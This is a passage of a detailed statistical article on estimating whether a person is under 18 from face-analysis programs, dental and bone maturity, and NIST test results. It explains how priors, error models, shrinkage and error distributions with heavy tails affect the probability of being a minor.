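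Usher-Smith and colleagues simulate two populations, each with 20% of people having the disease. In the first, the true values follow a single bell curve, with many people near the cut-off. The test detects 85% of the people with the disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it. In the second, the values form two separate humps with fewer people in between, and the test detects 98% and correctly clears 99%. A positive result then means an 81% probability of disease in the first population and 96% in the second, although the disease is equally common in both. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, a third of which showed a significant association between how common the disease was and how often the test was right.

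How accurate an age-estimation program appears also depends on the ages of the people it is tested on. If the minors were all exactly 10 and the adults all exactly 30, the constructed program would give an estimate of 18 or over to 0.4% of the minors and practically all the adults. If the minors were all exactly 17 and the adults all exactly 19, it would give that estimate to 37% of the minors and 63% of the adults. A single figure for how well a program separates minors from adults therefore can't be applied to a population with different ages, even if the share of minors is the same.

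### Equal odds do not make a neutral prior

One way to try to avoid the issue is to start from even odds, with half the people under 18 and half over. Konigsberg, Frankenberg and colleagues (2021) tried this for another legal limit, the minimum age of criminal responsibility, in *Prior Probabilities and the Age Threshold Problem*. They point out that a flat prior does not usually give even odds. An earlier study had used a flat prior from 16 to 26 years for a legal age of 18. Eight of those ten years are above 18, so the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of adulthood before anyone examined the teeth.

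Konigsberg and colleagues instead used a normal prior centred on the legal limit, which makes the prior odds even. Its standard deviation was about 0.54 years, which puts almost everybody within two years of the limit. Their evidence was the development of the first and second molars, modelled on X-rays of 2,666 people in London. The posterior odds rose well above even only when they assumed an unreasonably large standard deviation for the prior.

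If the prior is centred on 18 with a standard deviation of 0.54 years, the constructed estimate of 19.0 lowers the probability of being a minor only from 50% to 48%. With a standard deviation of 2 years, the probability falls to 43%, and with 10 years, to 37%. In the narrow group, a typical minor is only months younger than a typical adult, so they get nearly the same estimates. In the wide group, the minors include small children, who are very unlikely to get an estimate of 19. A researcher who chooses a wide prior will therefore report stronger evidence of adulthood from the same program, even though the starting probability is 50% in each case.

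In practice, the people whose ages are checked may be a narrow group. Konigsberg and colleagues quote a warning by Sironi and Taroni that people whose ages are at the extremes of a flat prior would generally not be sent for a forensic age assessment. Including those people makes the evidence look more decisive than it is for the borderline cases that are sent.

### Twelve priors for the same teeth and knees

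Petter Mostad, Andreas Schmeling and Fredrik Tamsen systematically compared priors in *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment*. Their data came from 542 German volunteers aged 12 to 24, 279 of them male. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans were used to grade the maturity of the knee end of the thigh bone in five stages, from 2c to 4, and of a wisdom tooth in eight stages, from A to H. They then estimated how likely each combination of stages is at each true age, which gives a forward error model with a pair of stages in place of an estimated age.

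They then applied the model to twelve illustrative priors. (They also show that results from past cases can improve a badly chosen prior.) The priors form four groups of three, and those in each group have the same share of adults. One prior in each group is a triangle that rises for three years and falls for seven. The other two are normal distributions with standard deviations of 2 years and 1 year. The table gives the published odds of *adulthood* for males with three findings, so a figure below 1 means the person is more likely to be a minor than an adult.

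| Share of adults (prior odds) | Shape of prior | Mean age | Knee 3c, tooth E | Knee 3c, tooth H | Knee 4, tooth H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (0.43) | Triangle | 16.91 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 30% (0.43) | Normal, SD 2 | 16.95 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 30% (0.43) | Normal, SD 1 | 17.48 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 50% (1) | Triangle | 18.25 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| 50% (1) | Normal, SD 2 | 18 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 1.28 |
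| 50% (1) | Normal, SD 1 | 18 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| 70% (2.33) | Triangle | 19.33 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 70% (2.33) | Normal, SD 2 | 19.05 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 2.13 |
| 70% (2.33) | Normal, SD 1 | 18.52 | 0.26 | 1.44 | 2.41 |
| 90% (9) | Triangle | 20.60 | 0.33 | 2.23 | 4.31 |
| 90% (9) | Normal, SD 2 | 20.56 | 0.18 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| 90% (9) | Normal, SD 1 | 19.28 | 0.71 | 4.13 | 7.32 |

Knee stage 4 with tooth stage H is the most mature finding possible. For a male with that finding, the odds of being an adult range from 0.60 to 7.32, depending on the prior. The probability that he is a minor therefore ranges from about 63% down to 12%.

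Some of these figures contradict the model that is supposed to have produced them. In the model, the chance of having a fully mature knee and tooth keeps rising with age. The finding is therefore more common among the adults of any group than among its minors, so it must raise the odds of adulthood whatever the prior. (An estimate of 19.0 doesn't have to, because many adults get a higher one.) Yet in five of the twelve rows, the published odds are lower than the prior odds. With 90% adults, for example, the odds should be above 9, but the highest published figure is 7.32. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy. It seems unwise to use the table to estimate the probability that an actual person is a minor.

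The paper's argument against using prior odds alone doesn't depend on the exact figures. Mostad and colleagues could see the attraction of prior odds. They are a single number, which a caseworker would find easier to understand and to develop experience with than a whole distribution of ages. The paper writes the posterior odds of adulthood as

prior odds × ∫ from 18 up of f(finding | a) g(a | A ≥ 18) da / ∫ up to 18 of f(finding | a) g(a | A < 18) da

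where g(a | A ≥ 18) is the distribution of ages among the adults and g(a | A < 18) the distribution among the minors. This is the same ratio of average likelihoods as before, with adults on top. To let caseworkers choose only the prior odds, one would have to fix both distributions and use them for everybody.

That shortcut doesn't work, because the odds differ too much among the three rows in each group. With 70% adults, a male with knee stage 3c and tooth stage H has published odds of 0.87, 1.03 or 1.44, so he is more likely to be a minor under the first prior and an adult under the other two. For knee stage 3c and tooth stage E, the odds are 0.09, 0.08 and 0.26. Mostad and colleagues conclude that the shortcut would lead to worse decisions in a considerable number of cases, since the odds can fall on either side of a reasonable cut-off. They suggest choosing from a set of complete priors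 instead.

The effect of the prior's shape also depends on the age estimate. Under the two normal priors with 70% adults, the constructed estimate of 19.0 gives a probability of being a minor of about 27% in both cases. An estimate of 15.0 gives 55% with the wider prior and 43% with the narrower one. The wider prior includes a fair number of 14- and 15-year-olds, who could easily get an estimate of 15. In the narrower prior, nearly all the minors are 16 or 17, so an estimate of 15 would be too low for almost everyone and distinguishes minors from adults less well.

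## Is the error tied to the true age or to the estimate?

In all the calculations so far, "an error of 3 years" has meant that estimates scatter around the true age. Many people would instead take an estimate of 19 to mean that the true age is 19, give or take 3 years. These are different models, and they can give very different probabilities of being under 18.

### Two models with the same error figure

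The forward error model is

E = A + noise

where the noise averages zero, has a standard deviation of 3 years and is independent of the true age. The backward error model, which describes the true age given the estimate, is

A = E + noise

where the noise has the same average and standard deviation but is independent of the estimate. In both models the typical distance between estimate and true age is the same, with an MAE of about 2.4 years. A published average error therefore doesn't tell us which model it belongs to.

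Under the backward model, the true ages of people with an estimate of 19 follow a bell curve centred on 19. The share below 18 is 37%, the same as the earlier result without the prior. The calculation doesn't use the population's age distribution, so the answer is 37% at the adult venue, in the even population and on the teen-heavy service, where the forward model gave 11%, 35% and 75%. It would also be 37% in a school class where every pupil is 17.

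A backward model can still be correct for a particular population. Someone could check the birth certificates of everybody there with an estimate of 19 and find that their ages do scatter around 19 with a standard deviation of 3. But that result would depend partly on the mix of ages in the population, so the model already contains a prior, even though none appears in the formula.

Statisticians call the forward kind of error "classical error" and the backward kind "Berkson error". In *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950), Joseph Berkson considered experiments in which the researcher controls one variable. If a researcher sets a heater to 60 degrees, the actual temperature will scatter around that setting. Berkson showed that this kind of error does not bias a straight line fitted to the results, whereas an error in measuring an existing quantity does.

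A face-analysis program measures an age that the person already has. Berkson error does occur with ages, though. If a register lists someone as 17 and an analyst records the midpoint, 17.5, the true age scatters around the recorded value.

### Why both models cannot hold

Write D for the error, E − A. Under the forward model, D is independent of the true age, so the variances add:

Var(E) = Var(A) + 9

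Under the backward model, D is independent of the estimate, and the variances add the other way:

Var(A) = Var(E) + 9

If both were true of the same population, substituting one equation into the other would give Var(A) = Var(A) + 18, which is impossible because the ages of any real group have a finite variance. The same argument works for an error of any size except zero. It doesn't require bell curves or even full independence, because the variances add whenever the error is uncorrelated with the quantity it is added to.

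The two models can still give nearly the same answer. If the prior is flat over the ages that could plausibly produce an estimate of 19, it cancels from Bayes' rule, and the forward model gives the same bell curve around 19 as the backward one. That is why the 35% for the even population is so close to 37%. A flat prior with no youngest or oldest age would make the two answers equal. The proof doesn't apply to such a prior, because its variance is infinite.

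The two models disagree near the edge of the same population. Under the backward model, 37% of people with an estimate of 14 are younger than 13, but the even population has nobody that young. Under the forward model, people with that estimate have an average true age of about 15.8.

### Telling the models apart

Anyone who has estimates and true ages for the same people can use the two variance equations to help check which model fits. The estimates vary more than the true ages under the forward model and less under the backward model. *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999), a set of university notes on linear models, gives the first equation for classical error and calls the difference from Berkson error "quite subtle", but the difference is clear in the constructed example. True ages in the even population have a standard deviation of 4.9 years, while the estimates would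 have a standard deviation of 5.8 years under the forward model and 3.9 years under the backward model.

The check can also rule out the backward model without any estimates. If the true ages in a group have a standard deviation of less than 3 years, the backward equation gives the estimates a negative variance, which is impossible. So a backward error of 3 years can't apply to a single school year, or to any other group of people so close in age.

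Averaging the errors separately among people with the same true age and among people with the same estimate is more informative than comparing variances. The average error is zero at every true age under the forward model and at every estimate under the backward model. Comparing variances isn't conclusive, because a program might also stretch or compress the age scale.

Grouping results by true age and grouping them by estimate can give opposite impressions of the same program. Under the forward model in the even population, the program is right on average for people of every age, but people with an estimate of 14 are 15.8 on average, and people with an estimate of 29 are 27.2. Someone who grouped the results by estimate would conclude that low estimates are too low and high estimates are too high. Under the backward model, someone who grouped them by true age would conclude the reverse,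 that estimates are too high for young people and too low for old people.

### Why a trained program shrinks its estimates

Developers often train age-estimation programs to make the average squared error as small as possible. Suppose that a training set contains many people whose faces look alike to the program but whose true ages differ. The program has to report one number, c, for all of them. For this group,

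average of (A − c)² = variance of A + (average of A − c)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals the group's average true age. An ideal program of this kind therefore reports the average age of the people in the training set who look like the person in the photograph. This average is the posterior mean when the prior is the distribution of ages in the training set.

*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about programs that predict numbers from images, with age estimation as one of its main examples. Most training photographs show adults, and few show children or old people. A program trained on squared error learns how likely each age is *in the training data* given the image, so ages that are rare in training get too little weight.

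In a constructed case, the training ages follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10 years. From each face the program extracts a noisy signal of age, S, which equals the true age plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 years. The signal follows the forward model. But the program reports the posterior mean, which weights the signal and the training mean by their precisions, 1/9 and 1/100:

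E = (100 × S + 9 × 30) / 109 ≈ 0.92 × S + 2.5

Every estimate moves about 8% of the way from the signal towards 30. This is shrinkage. To get a reported age of 19, the signal must be

S = (109 × 19 − 270) / 100 ≈ 18.0

In the training population, people with an estimated age of 19 have an average true age of exactly 19, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 years, so checking their birth certificates would reveal no bias. But people who are exactly 18 get an average estimate of 19.0, which is one year too high. If the pass mark is an estimate of 18, about 51% of people aged exactly 17 pass, compared with 37% if the program reported its signal unchanged.

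To find the probability of being under 18 in another population, we need to use the signal of 18.0 with its forward error of 3 years. The table compares the result with the one we would get by treating the reported 19 as an unbiased estimate.

| Constructed population | Under 18, treating 19 as unbiased | Under 18, using the signal of 18.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | 25% | 36% |
| Adult venue | 11% | 17% |
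| Even population | 35% | 47% |
| Teen-heavy service | 75% | 83% |

The 25% in the first row comes from applying the training prior twice, once inside the program and once in the calculation afterwards. In the other rows, the estimate already includes the training prior when the analyst applies the prior for the new population. In this example, the mistake always makes the person look older because the training mean is far above 18.

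The shrinkage is stronger when the error is larger relative to the spread of the training ages. With a training spread of 3 years, the program would report the midpoint between the signal and the training mean. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) describes the same dependence when a model's input measurements are noisy, and notes that neither unlimited training data nor perfectly balanced data removes the effect. If the constructed program had been trained on the even population, it would report 15.8 for a signal of 14, because that population has no one under 13 to balance the older people who give the same signal.

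When the training ages don't follow a bell curve, estimates move towards ages that are common in the training set, which need not be near the mean. For a normal error, Tweedie's formula gives the size of the shift:

E = S + 9 × (slope of the logarithm of the density of signals at S)

Here 9 is the variance of the error. In the constructed case, the slope at a signal of 18.0 is 12/109, or 0.11, so the shift is about 1 year, as before. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) uses ideas from this formula to undo shrinkage in poverty estimates made from satellite images. It also describes a simpler correction, which compares predictions with known values in data kept out of training.

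Changing the measure of error doesn't get rid of the prior. An ideal program trained to minimise absolute error reports the median age of the people in the training set who look alike, instead of their mean age. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, trained a program called SwinAge on 1.45 million photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Training began with something close to squared error and gradually shifted to a measure that gives very large errors little extra weight, because some recorded ages are wrong. The later measure favours the age around which the look-alikes cluster most densely. The mean, median and densest age all depend on who was in the training set, and they are equal when the look-alikes' ages follow a symmetrical bell curve.

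Ren and colleagues propose training the program as if all ages had been equally common. During training, their method multiplies the program's predicted distribution by the age distribution of the training set before comparing the result with the data, so the program itself learns the distribution for a balanced population. The estimate still depends on a prior, but that prior is now flat instead of skewed towards adults, which makes it easier to know what to correct for.

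Fully undoing the shrinkage makes the average error larger. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) describes a program that estimates age from brain scans, and its estimates were too high for young people and too low for older ones. A straight-line correction removed this pattern but raised the MAE from 7.30 to 8.79 years. The increase is small in the constructed case, where converting reports back into signals raises the standard deviation of the error on the training population from 2.9 to 3 years. Even so, a developer judged only on average error has a reason to leave the shrinkage in.

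Shrinkage also distorts comparisons between groups. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) shows that when predictions shrink by some factor, the measured relationship between age and another variable shrinks by the same factor, provided the other variable affects the predictions only through age. In the constructed case, two groups whose average true ages differ by 10 years would have average estimates that differ by only 9.2 years.

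### Age mimicry in skeletons

Researchers who estimate age at death from skeletons ran into this problem long before face-analysis programs existed. They use a reference sample of skeletons with known ages to estimate age from the bones and teeth of skeletons of unknown age. In 1982, Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and Claude Masset argued that these estimates depended heavily on the ages in the reference sample, an effect later named "age mimicry".

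Many traditional methods use a backward model, assigning to each stage of bone development the average age of the reference skeletons at that stage. If the reference sample contains more old people, the average age at every stage goes up, even though bones develop the same way. The constructed program behaves similarly. It would report 18.6 for the face it now estimates at 19.0 if the training mean were 25 instead of 30 and everything else stayed the same, and 19.8 if the training mean were 40.

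Navitainuck, Vach and colleagues (2022), in *Age-at-death estimation in archaeological samples*, applied fifteen established methods to 675 adult skeletons from an early medieval cemetery in Mannheim, Germany. One person did all the scoring, so differences between observers could not explain the results. Differences in the average age of the reference samples accounted for up to 80% of the variation in the methods' estimates of the cemetery's average age. A gap of 3 to 4 years between the average ages of two reference samples could change the cemetery's estimated average by 1 year.

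In the shrinkage formula, that would give the reference mean between a quarter and a third of the weight. This is more than the 8% in the constructed face example because adult bones are a much noisier guide to age. The comparison is rough, since the fifteen methods also use different bones and were developed on different populations.

Konigsberg and Frankenberg (1992), in *Estimation of age structure in anthropological demography*, showed mathematically and by simulation that sorting individuals into estimated age classes gives a biased picture of a population's ages. They suggested that inappropriate statistics explain why ancient cemeteries seem to contain few old people. They adapted a method that fisheries scientists had developed to infer the ages of fish from their lengths.

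The remedy is to use the reference sample only for the forward model, which gives how likely each feature is at each age. Navitainuck, Vach and colleagues (2024), in *Osteological age-at-death estimation in an archaeological sample avoiding age-mimicry*, estimate this first, then the age distribution of the whole cemetery, and calculate individual ages last. They say the method has been available for more than two decades but archaeologists rarely use it. It needs better software, and more information about the reference sample than older publications tend to provide.

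Adding a prior afterwards can remove the mimicry and also improve accuracy. Lucy, Aykroyd and Pollard (2002), in *Nonparametric calibration for age estimation*, compared a Bayesian method with multiple regression on teeth from adults of known age. The Bayesian estimates were less biased, most noticeably for the youngest and oldest people, whom shrinkage affects most because they are furthest from the mean.

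### Which way should the regression run?

Age mimicry is one case of an older argument in statistics about calibration, which means learning to convert the readings of an instrument into true values. The data are pairs of readings and true values. One can fit a line that predicts the reading from the true value,

reading = α + β × age

and solve it for the age, which gives (reading − α) / β. This is *classical calibration*, which Churchill Eisenhart described in 1939. Or one can fit a line that predicts the age directly from the reading, which is *inverse calibration*. With unlimited data in the constructed training population, classical calibration turns the signal of 18.0 into an age of 18.0, and inverse calibration turns it into 19.0.

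Eno (1999) recounts the dispute in *Noninformative Prior Bayesian Analysis for Statistical Calibration Problems*. In 1967, R. G. Krutchkoff recommended the inverse method because it always had the smaller mean squared error in his simulations. E. J. Williams objected in 1969 that mean squared error was the wrong standard. The classical estimate has an infinite mean squared error because its formula divides by the fitted slope β, which can be very close to zero. But every unbiased estimate of the true value also has an infinite mean squared error, so the standard would rule out all of them.

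In the same year, Berkson pointed out that the inverse method stays biased however many calibration measurements one collects, and that its advantage is largest near the average of the calibration values. In the constructed program, the method's shrunken estimates have a smaller mean squared error than the signal for true ages between about 15.5 and 44.5, and a larger one outside that range. At 18, the mean squared error is 8.6 for the shrunken estimate and 9 for the signal, so the shrunken estimate is slightly more accurate by this measure, even though it makes 18-year-olds look a year older on average. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) found that Krutchkoff's claim held only for small samples and that taking several readings of the same object reduced the inverse method's advantage.

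Toutenburg and Shalabh (2001), in *Synthesizing the classical and inverse methods in linear calibration*, also object to the inverse line on causal grounds, because true values influence readings and not the other way round. A person's age affects how their face looks, but changing the face with make-up doesn't change their age. They object to the classical line too, because it predicts readings when the aim is to predict true values. They propose two mixtures of the methods. Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still described the debate as unresolved.

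Eno explains that in 1970 Bruce Hoadley derived the inverse estimate from Bayes' rule by using a particular prior for the unknown value. The prior is a bell-like curve centred on the average of the calibration values, and with a large calibration sample its spread is nearly the same as theirs. Inverse calibration is therefore suitable for calculating the probability of being under 18 if the new person comes from a population like the calibration sample. Otherwise, it applies the wrong prior. Classical calibration doesn't include a prior, so its result must be combined with one to give a probability.

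Prince and Konigsberg (2008), in *New Formulae for Estimating Age-at-Death in the Balkans Utilizing Lamendin's Dental Technique*, give similar advice. They accept inverse calibration in forensic work if a suitable reference sample exists, and recommend classical calibration when little is known about the ages in the target population. Classical calibration gives wider intervals, which they consider acceptable because it avoids bias. For their own sample of 401 teeth from Kosovo, they built a prior from known ages, combined it with a forward model of the teeth, and got a lower average error than with two inverse formulas.

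The choice of calibration sample also matters. A researcher might include equal numbers of people at every age, to have enough to measure the error at each one. Athar and colleagues balanced their test set this way. Balancing doesn't distort the error among 17-year-olds, but it means that the share of 17-year-olds among people with an estimate of 19 depends on how many 17-year-olds the researchers included.

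### Moving a result to another population

Suppose that someone has a good backward model from one population, such as a table of true ages for everyone with an estimate of 19, and wants the answer for a different population. Bayes' rule says that the old table is proportional to P(e | a) × p_old(a), where p_old(a) is the old prior. Dividing by the old prior leaves the likelihood, and multiplying by the new prior gives the new posterior:

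p_new(a | e) ∝ p_old(a | e) × p_new(a) / p_old(a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 100%.

In the even population, 35.5% of people with an estimate of 19.0 are minors and 64.5% are adults. To move this result to the teen-heavy service, compare the share of people per year of age. Below 18, each year contains 14% of the service's users and 5.9% of the even population, so the weight is 2.38. Above 18, the shares are 2.5% and 5.9%, so the weight is 0.425. The minors' share becomes

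(35.5 × 2.38) / (35.5 × 2.38 + 64.5 × 0.425) ≈ 75%

which is what the forward model gave. One weight for all minors and one for all adults is enough here because both populations are flat within each group. In general, every age needs its own weight.

The trained program is an example. In its training population, the people it reports as 19 have true ages that follow a bell curve with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2.9 years. Dividing this curve by the training prior gives the likelihood of the original signal, a bell curve centred on 18.0 with a standard deviation of 3 years. Multiplying that likelihood by the teen-heavy prior gives an 83% probability of being under 18. The weights vary within the groups, from about 10 at age 15.5 to 7.7 at 17.5, because the training set has fewer 15-year-olds than 17-year-olds.

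The formula is well known in machine learning, where age would be called the "label" and a change in how common each age is would be called "label shift". *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) derives the new distribution the same way, multiplying by the ratio of new to old label frequencies and rescaling. Most methods deal with a limited number of categories. According to *Learning under Target Shift* (2026), continuous labels have had comparatively little attention.

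All of this assumes that P(E | A) is the same in both populations. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states the general condition that inputs with the same label must have the same distribution in the old and new data. For age checks, this means that 17-year-olds on the new service must get the same distribution of estimates as 17-year-olds in the old population. The assumption could fail if the new service uses a different camera or has a different mix of 17-year-olds.

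Suppose a new camera makes everyone in the even population look a year older. The ages haven't changed, so all the weights are 1 and the formula still gives 35% for an estimate of 19. But that estimate now corresponds to 18 on the old camera, and the correct probability is 47%. Changing the prior can't fix this, because the error is in the likelihood, so someone has to measure the new camera's errors.

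Even if the assumption holds, the old data must include the ages that matter. A model fitted only to adults has p_old(a) = 0 below 18, so the formula would divide by zero, and the model provides no information about minors. If the old data contain only a few minors, the formula works but multiplies a poorly measured share by a large weight. Some programs report a probability for every age instead of a single number, and those probabilities need checking before the weights are applied. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* warns that such probabilities are often overconfident, and the weights would carry that overconfidence into the new population.

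### When the size of the error depends on age

The calculation also simplifies by assuming an error of exactly 3 years at every age. Athar and colleagues report that SwinAge has an MAE of 0.75 years at age 5, 2.07 at 18 and 3.76 at 60. They measured these errors against the ages declared to Aadhaar, some of which may be false.

Features of bones and teeth also become more variable with age. In *Mixed cumulative probit*, Stull, Chu and colleagues (2023) modelled six such features, including thigh bone length and the development of a molar, in 1,296 people from birth to age 22. For each feature, they compared a model with constant spread against one in which the spread grows with true age. The model with growing spread did better for five of the six features when tested on people left out of the fitting.

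A forward model can easily include this, because it describes the estimates separately at each true age. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 years for minors and 3.5 for adults (constructed figures, with a sudden change at 18 to keep the arithmetic short). For an estimate of 19 in the even population, the two areas under the bell curves are

- minors: Φ(−1/2) − Φ(−6/2) ≈ 0.307
- adults: Φ(11/3.5) − Φ(−1/3.5) ≈ 0.612

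and the probability of being under 18 is 0.307 / (0.307 + 0.612), or about 33%. With the same error of 3 years for everyone it was 35%.

Estimates of adults scatter more than estimates of minors. The error for 19-year-olds is 3.5 years, and a bell curve of that width around the estimate gives a probability of Φ(−1/3.5), or 39%, of being under 18. But this calculation applies the adult error to minors too. Because the scatter varies with true age, the likelihood as a function of true age is not a single bell curve, and a flat prior no longer makes the forward and backward answers agree.

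In the grid calculation, the constant in front of the exponential, 1 / (standard deviation × √(2π)), no longer cancels, because the standard deviation differs between minors and adults. Leaving the constant out would give 22% instead of 33%.

For an estimate of 19, all these differences are modest, because 19 is close to 18 and both minors and adults get that estimate fairly often. They are much larger for an estimate of 25, which a minor could get only through a very large error. In the even population, the probability of being under 18 at that estimate is about 1.0% if the standard deviation is 3 years for everyone. With 2 years for minors and 3.5 for adults, it is about 0.03%. Putting a spread of 3.5 years around the estimate gives 2.3%, almost 90 times as much. The 0.03% figure also depends on the bell curve being accurate three and a half standard deviations from its centre, where a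 few badly wrong estimates could make the true probability many times higher.

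## Where do the error figures come from, and how well do they fit?

The assumed error of 3 years is realistic for one of the better face-analysis programs, at least for young adults in good photographs. The bell curve fits less well, because real programs make very large errors more often than it predicts. Their errors also vary with the person's sex and region of birth, and with the camera.

### NIST's tests

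Developers send NIST their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs of people whose ages it knows. The first report by Hanaoka and colleagues, in May 2024, covered six programs and about eleven million photographs from four sources. The August 2025 edition covers 33 programs. Testing continues, and in July 2026 NIST issued a report card for a program from the US company Bynn Intelligence (NIST, 2026).

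| Photo set | Photographs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcams at US border crossings |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | US police, after an arrest |
| Application | 1.1 million | Interviews at US immigration offices, with people from over 100 countries |

Hanaoka and colleagues report many of the results by true age, such as the share of 17-year-olds who get an estimate of 25 or over, which is the form a forward error model requires. But the youngest people in the application and border photographs are 14, and the youngest in the mugshots are 17, so only the visa photographs provide errors for 13-year-olds. The mugshots also have only a year of birth instead of a full date, which leaves the true age uncertain by up to a year.

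The tests don't cover disguises, make-up or repeat attempts. A minor who is trying to look older may therefore pass at a higher rate than the published one.

Programs have improved. On the Mexican visa photographs, the most accurate program of 2014 had an MAE of 4.3 years, while regula-000, from Regula Forensics, now has an MAE of 2.6 years. A program that is more accurate on average can still be less accurate for a particular person. None of the 33 programs comes closer to the true age than the 2014 program on more than about two thirds of the photographs.

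### Is an error of 3 years about right?

For people aged 18 to 24 in the application photographs, regula-000 has an MAE of 2.2 years, and its absolute errors have a standard deviation of 2.1 years. The average of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance, so we can combine the two figures:

root-mean-square error = √(2.2² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.0 years

This equals the standard deviation of the error if the program is right on average. The same calculation gives 4.3 years for cvut-001, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, and 7.0 years for hzailu-001, which has the largest errors on these photographs.

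The same figures show that the errors don't follow a bell curve. For any bell curve centred on zero, the standard deviation of the absolute errors is 0.76 times the MAE. If the program is biased, the curve is centred elsewhere and the ratio is lower. The ratio is 0.95 for regula-000 and above 0.76 for 31 of the 33 programs. The other two have the largest average errors, which suggests a large bias.

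A ratio above 0.76 means that small and very large errors are both more common than in a bell curve with the same root-mean-square error. Half of regula-000's errors are below 1.7 years, compared with 2.0 years for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years.

### Large errors are more common than the bell curve predicts

The age of 25 matters in practice because the Challenge-25 rule lets through anyone estimated at 25 or over and asks everyone else for further proof of age. A person aged 17.5 passes only if the estimate is at least 7.5 years too high. With a standard deviation of 3 years, that is 2.5 standard deviations, and the bell curve gives a probability of about 0.6%. The table compares these predictions with the measured rates for regula-000 on the application photographs.

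| Age at last birthday | Estimated at 25 or over: bell curve, SD 3 (constructed) | Estimated at 25 or over: regula-000 (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 18 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 19 | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 12.0% |

At age 17, the measured rate is about four times the predicted rate. At a pass mark of 28, the measured rate is 0.5%, about twenty times the predicted 0.02%.

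Bias could explain part of the gap. On the Mexican visa photographs, regula-000's estimates are 1.2 years too high on average. If the same were true here, a bell curve with that bias and the same root-mean-square error would give 1.2% at age 17, half the measured rate.

Another part comes from how Hanaoka and colleagues average the rates. Each measured rate in the table is the mean of twelve rates, one for each sex in six regions of birth, so a small group with a high rate counts as much as a large group with a low one. Without this equal weighting of the groups, 0.3% of the boys and 1.2% of the girls aged 14 to 17 get an estimate of 25 or over. The boys' rate is within the range that the bell curve predicts for those ages, but the girls' rate is twice what it predicts for 17-year-olds.

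Mixing different kinds of people can also produce more large errors than a single bell curve would, even if the errors within each group follow a bell curve. In a constructed example, 90% of people aged 17.5 get estimates that are right on average and 10% get estimates that are 5 years too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years in both groups. The overall root-mean-square error is again about 3 years. An estimate of 25 or over is given to 0.1% of the first group and 16% of the second, which is 1.7% of everyone. A single bell curve would give 0.6%, so the share is almost three times as high, and more than nine in ten of the people with such an estimate belong to the smaller group.

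A mixture of groups has thicker tails when a minority has a large bias, or when some groups have much more scattered errors than others. It doesn't when half the people get estimates 2 years too high and half 2 years too low. With the same overall error of 3 years, only 0.35% would pass in that case.

Widening the bell curve to a standard deviation of 3.8 years would match all seven measured rates in the table to within 0.4 percentage points, but the curve would then be too wide for ordinary errors, with an MAE of 3.0 years instead of 2.2. It would still be too narrow for very large errors, since it predicts a pass rate of 0.3% for 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 28.

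The shape of the error curve affects the probability of being under 18. A double exponential curve has a sharper peak and thicker tails than a bell curve. Regula-000's median and mean errors lie between those of the two shapes. In the constructed even population, replacing the bell curve with a double exponential of the same standard deviation lowers the probability at an estimate of 19.0 from 35% to 29%, because more of the people with that estimate have true ages close to 19. At an estimate of 25.0, the probability rises from 1.0% to 1.8%.

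The MAE gives little information about the tails. On the application photographs of people aged 18 to 24, idemia-002 and cyberlink-001 both have an MAE of 2.6 years. But idemia-002 estimates 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, while cyberlink-001 does so for 4.7%. In the conference slides *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) warns that the errors can be asymmetric and recommends error measures that fit the application.

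### How many of the people who pass are minors?

For the result "25 or over", there is no need to assume any curve. The measured pass rates are themselves the likelihoods, so they can go straight into Bayes' rule. Take a population spread evenly over ages 14 to 20, with 1,000 people at each age. Adding up regula-000's rates gives

- minors who pass: 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 = 41
- adults who pass: 40 + 76 + 120 = 236

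so minors make up 41 of the 277 people who pass, or 15%. Before the check they were 57% of the population. The next table repeats the calculation for other programs and for a pass mark of 28.

| Program | Minors passed at 25 | Adults passed at 25 | Minors among those passed at 25 | Minors among those passed at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 41 | 236 | 15% | 15% |
| idemia-002 | 33 | 189 | 15% | 17% |
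| yoti-003 | 133 | 488 | 21% | 20% |
| viante-000 | 872 | 1,721 | 34% | 24% |
| cvut-001 | 384 | 718 | 35% | 27% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 1,077 | 1,271 | 46% | 41% |
| Bell curve, SD 3 (constructed) | 10 | 115 | 8% | 3% |

The program viante-000 passes more than twice as many minors as cvut-001, but it also passes more than twice as many of the young adults, so minors make up almost the same share of those who pass under either program.

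Under the bell curve, raising the pass mark from 25 to 28 more than halves the share of minors among those who pass. For regula-000, the share stays at 15%, because the number who pass falls by the same large proportion among minors and adults aged 18 to 20. A very high estimate from this program is therefore weaker evidence of adulthood than the bell curve suggests, at least when distinguishing minors from young adults. The figures for 28 rest on few errors (regula-000 passes only about 10 of the 4,000 minors), so a difference of a percentage point or two between programs means little.

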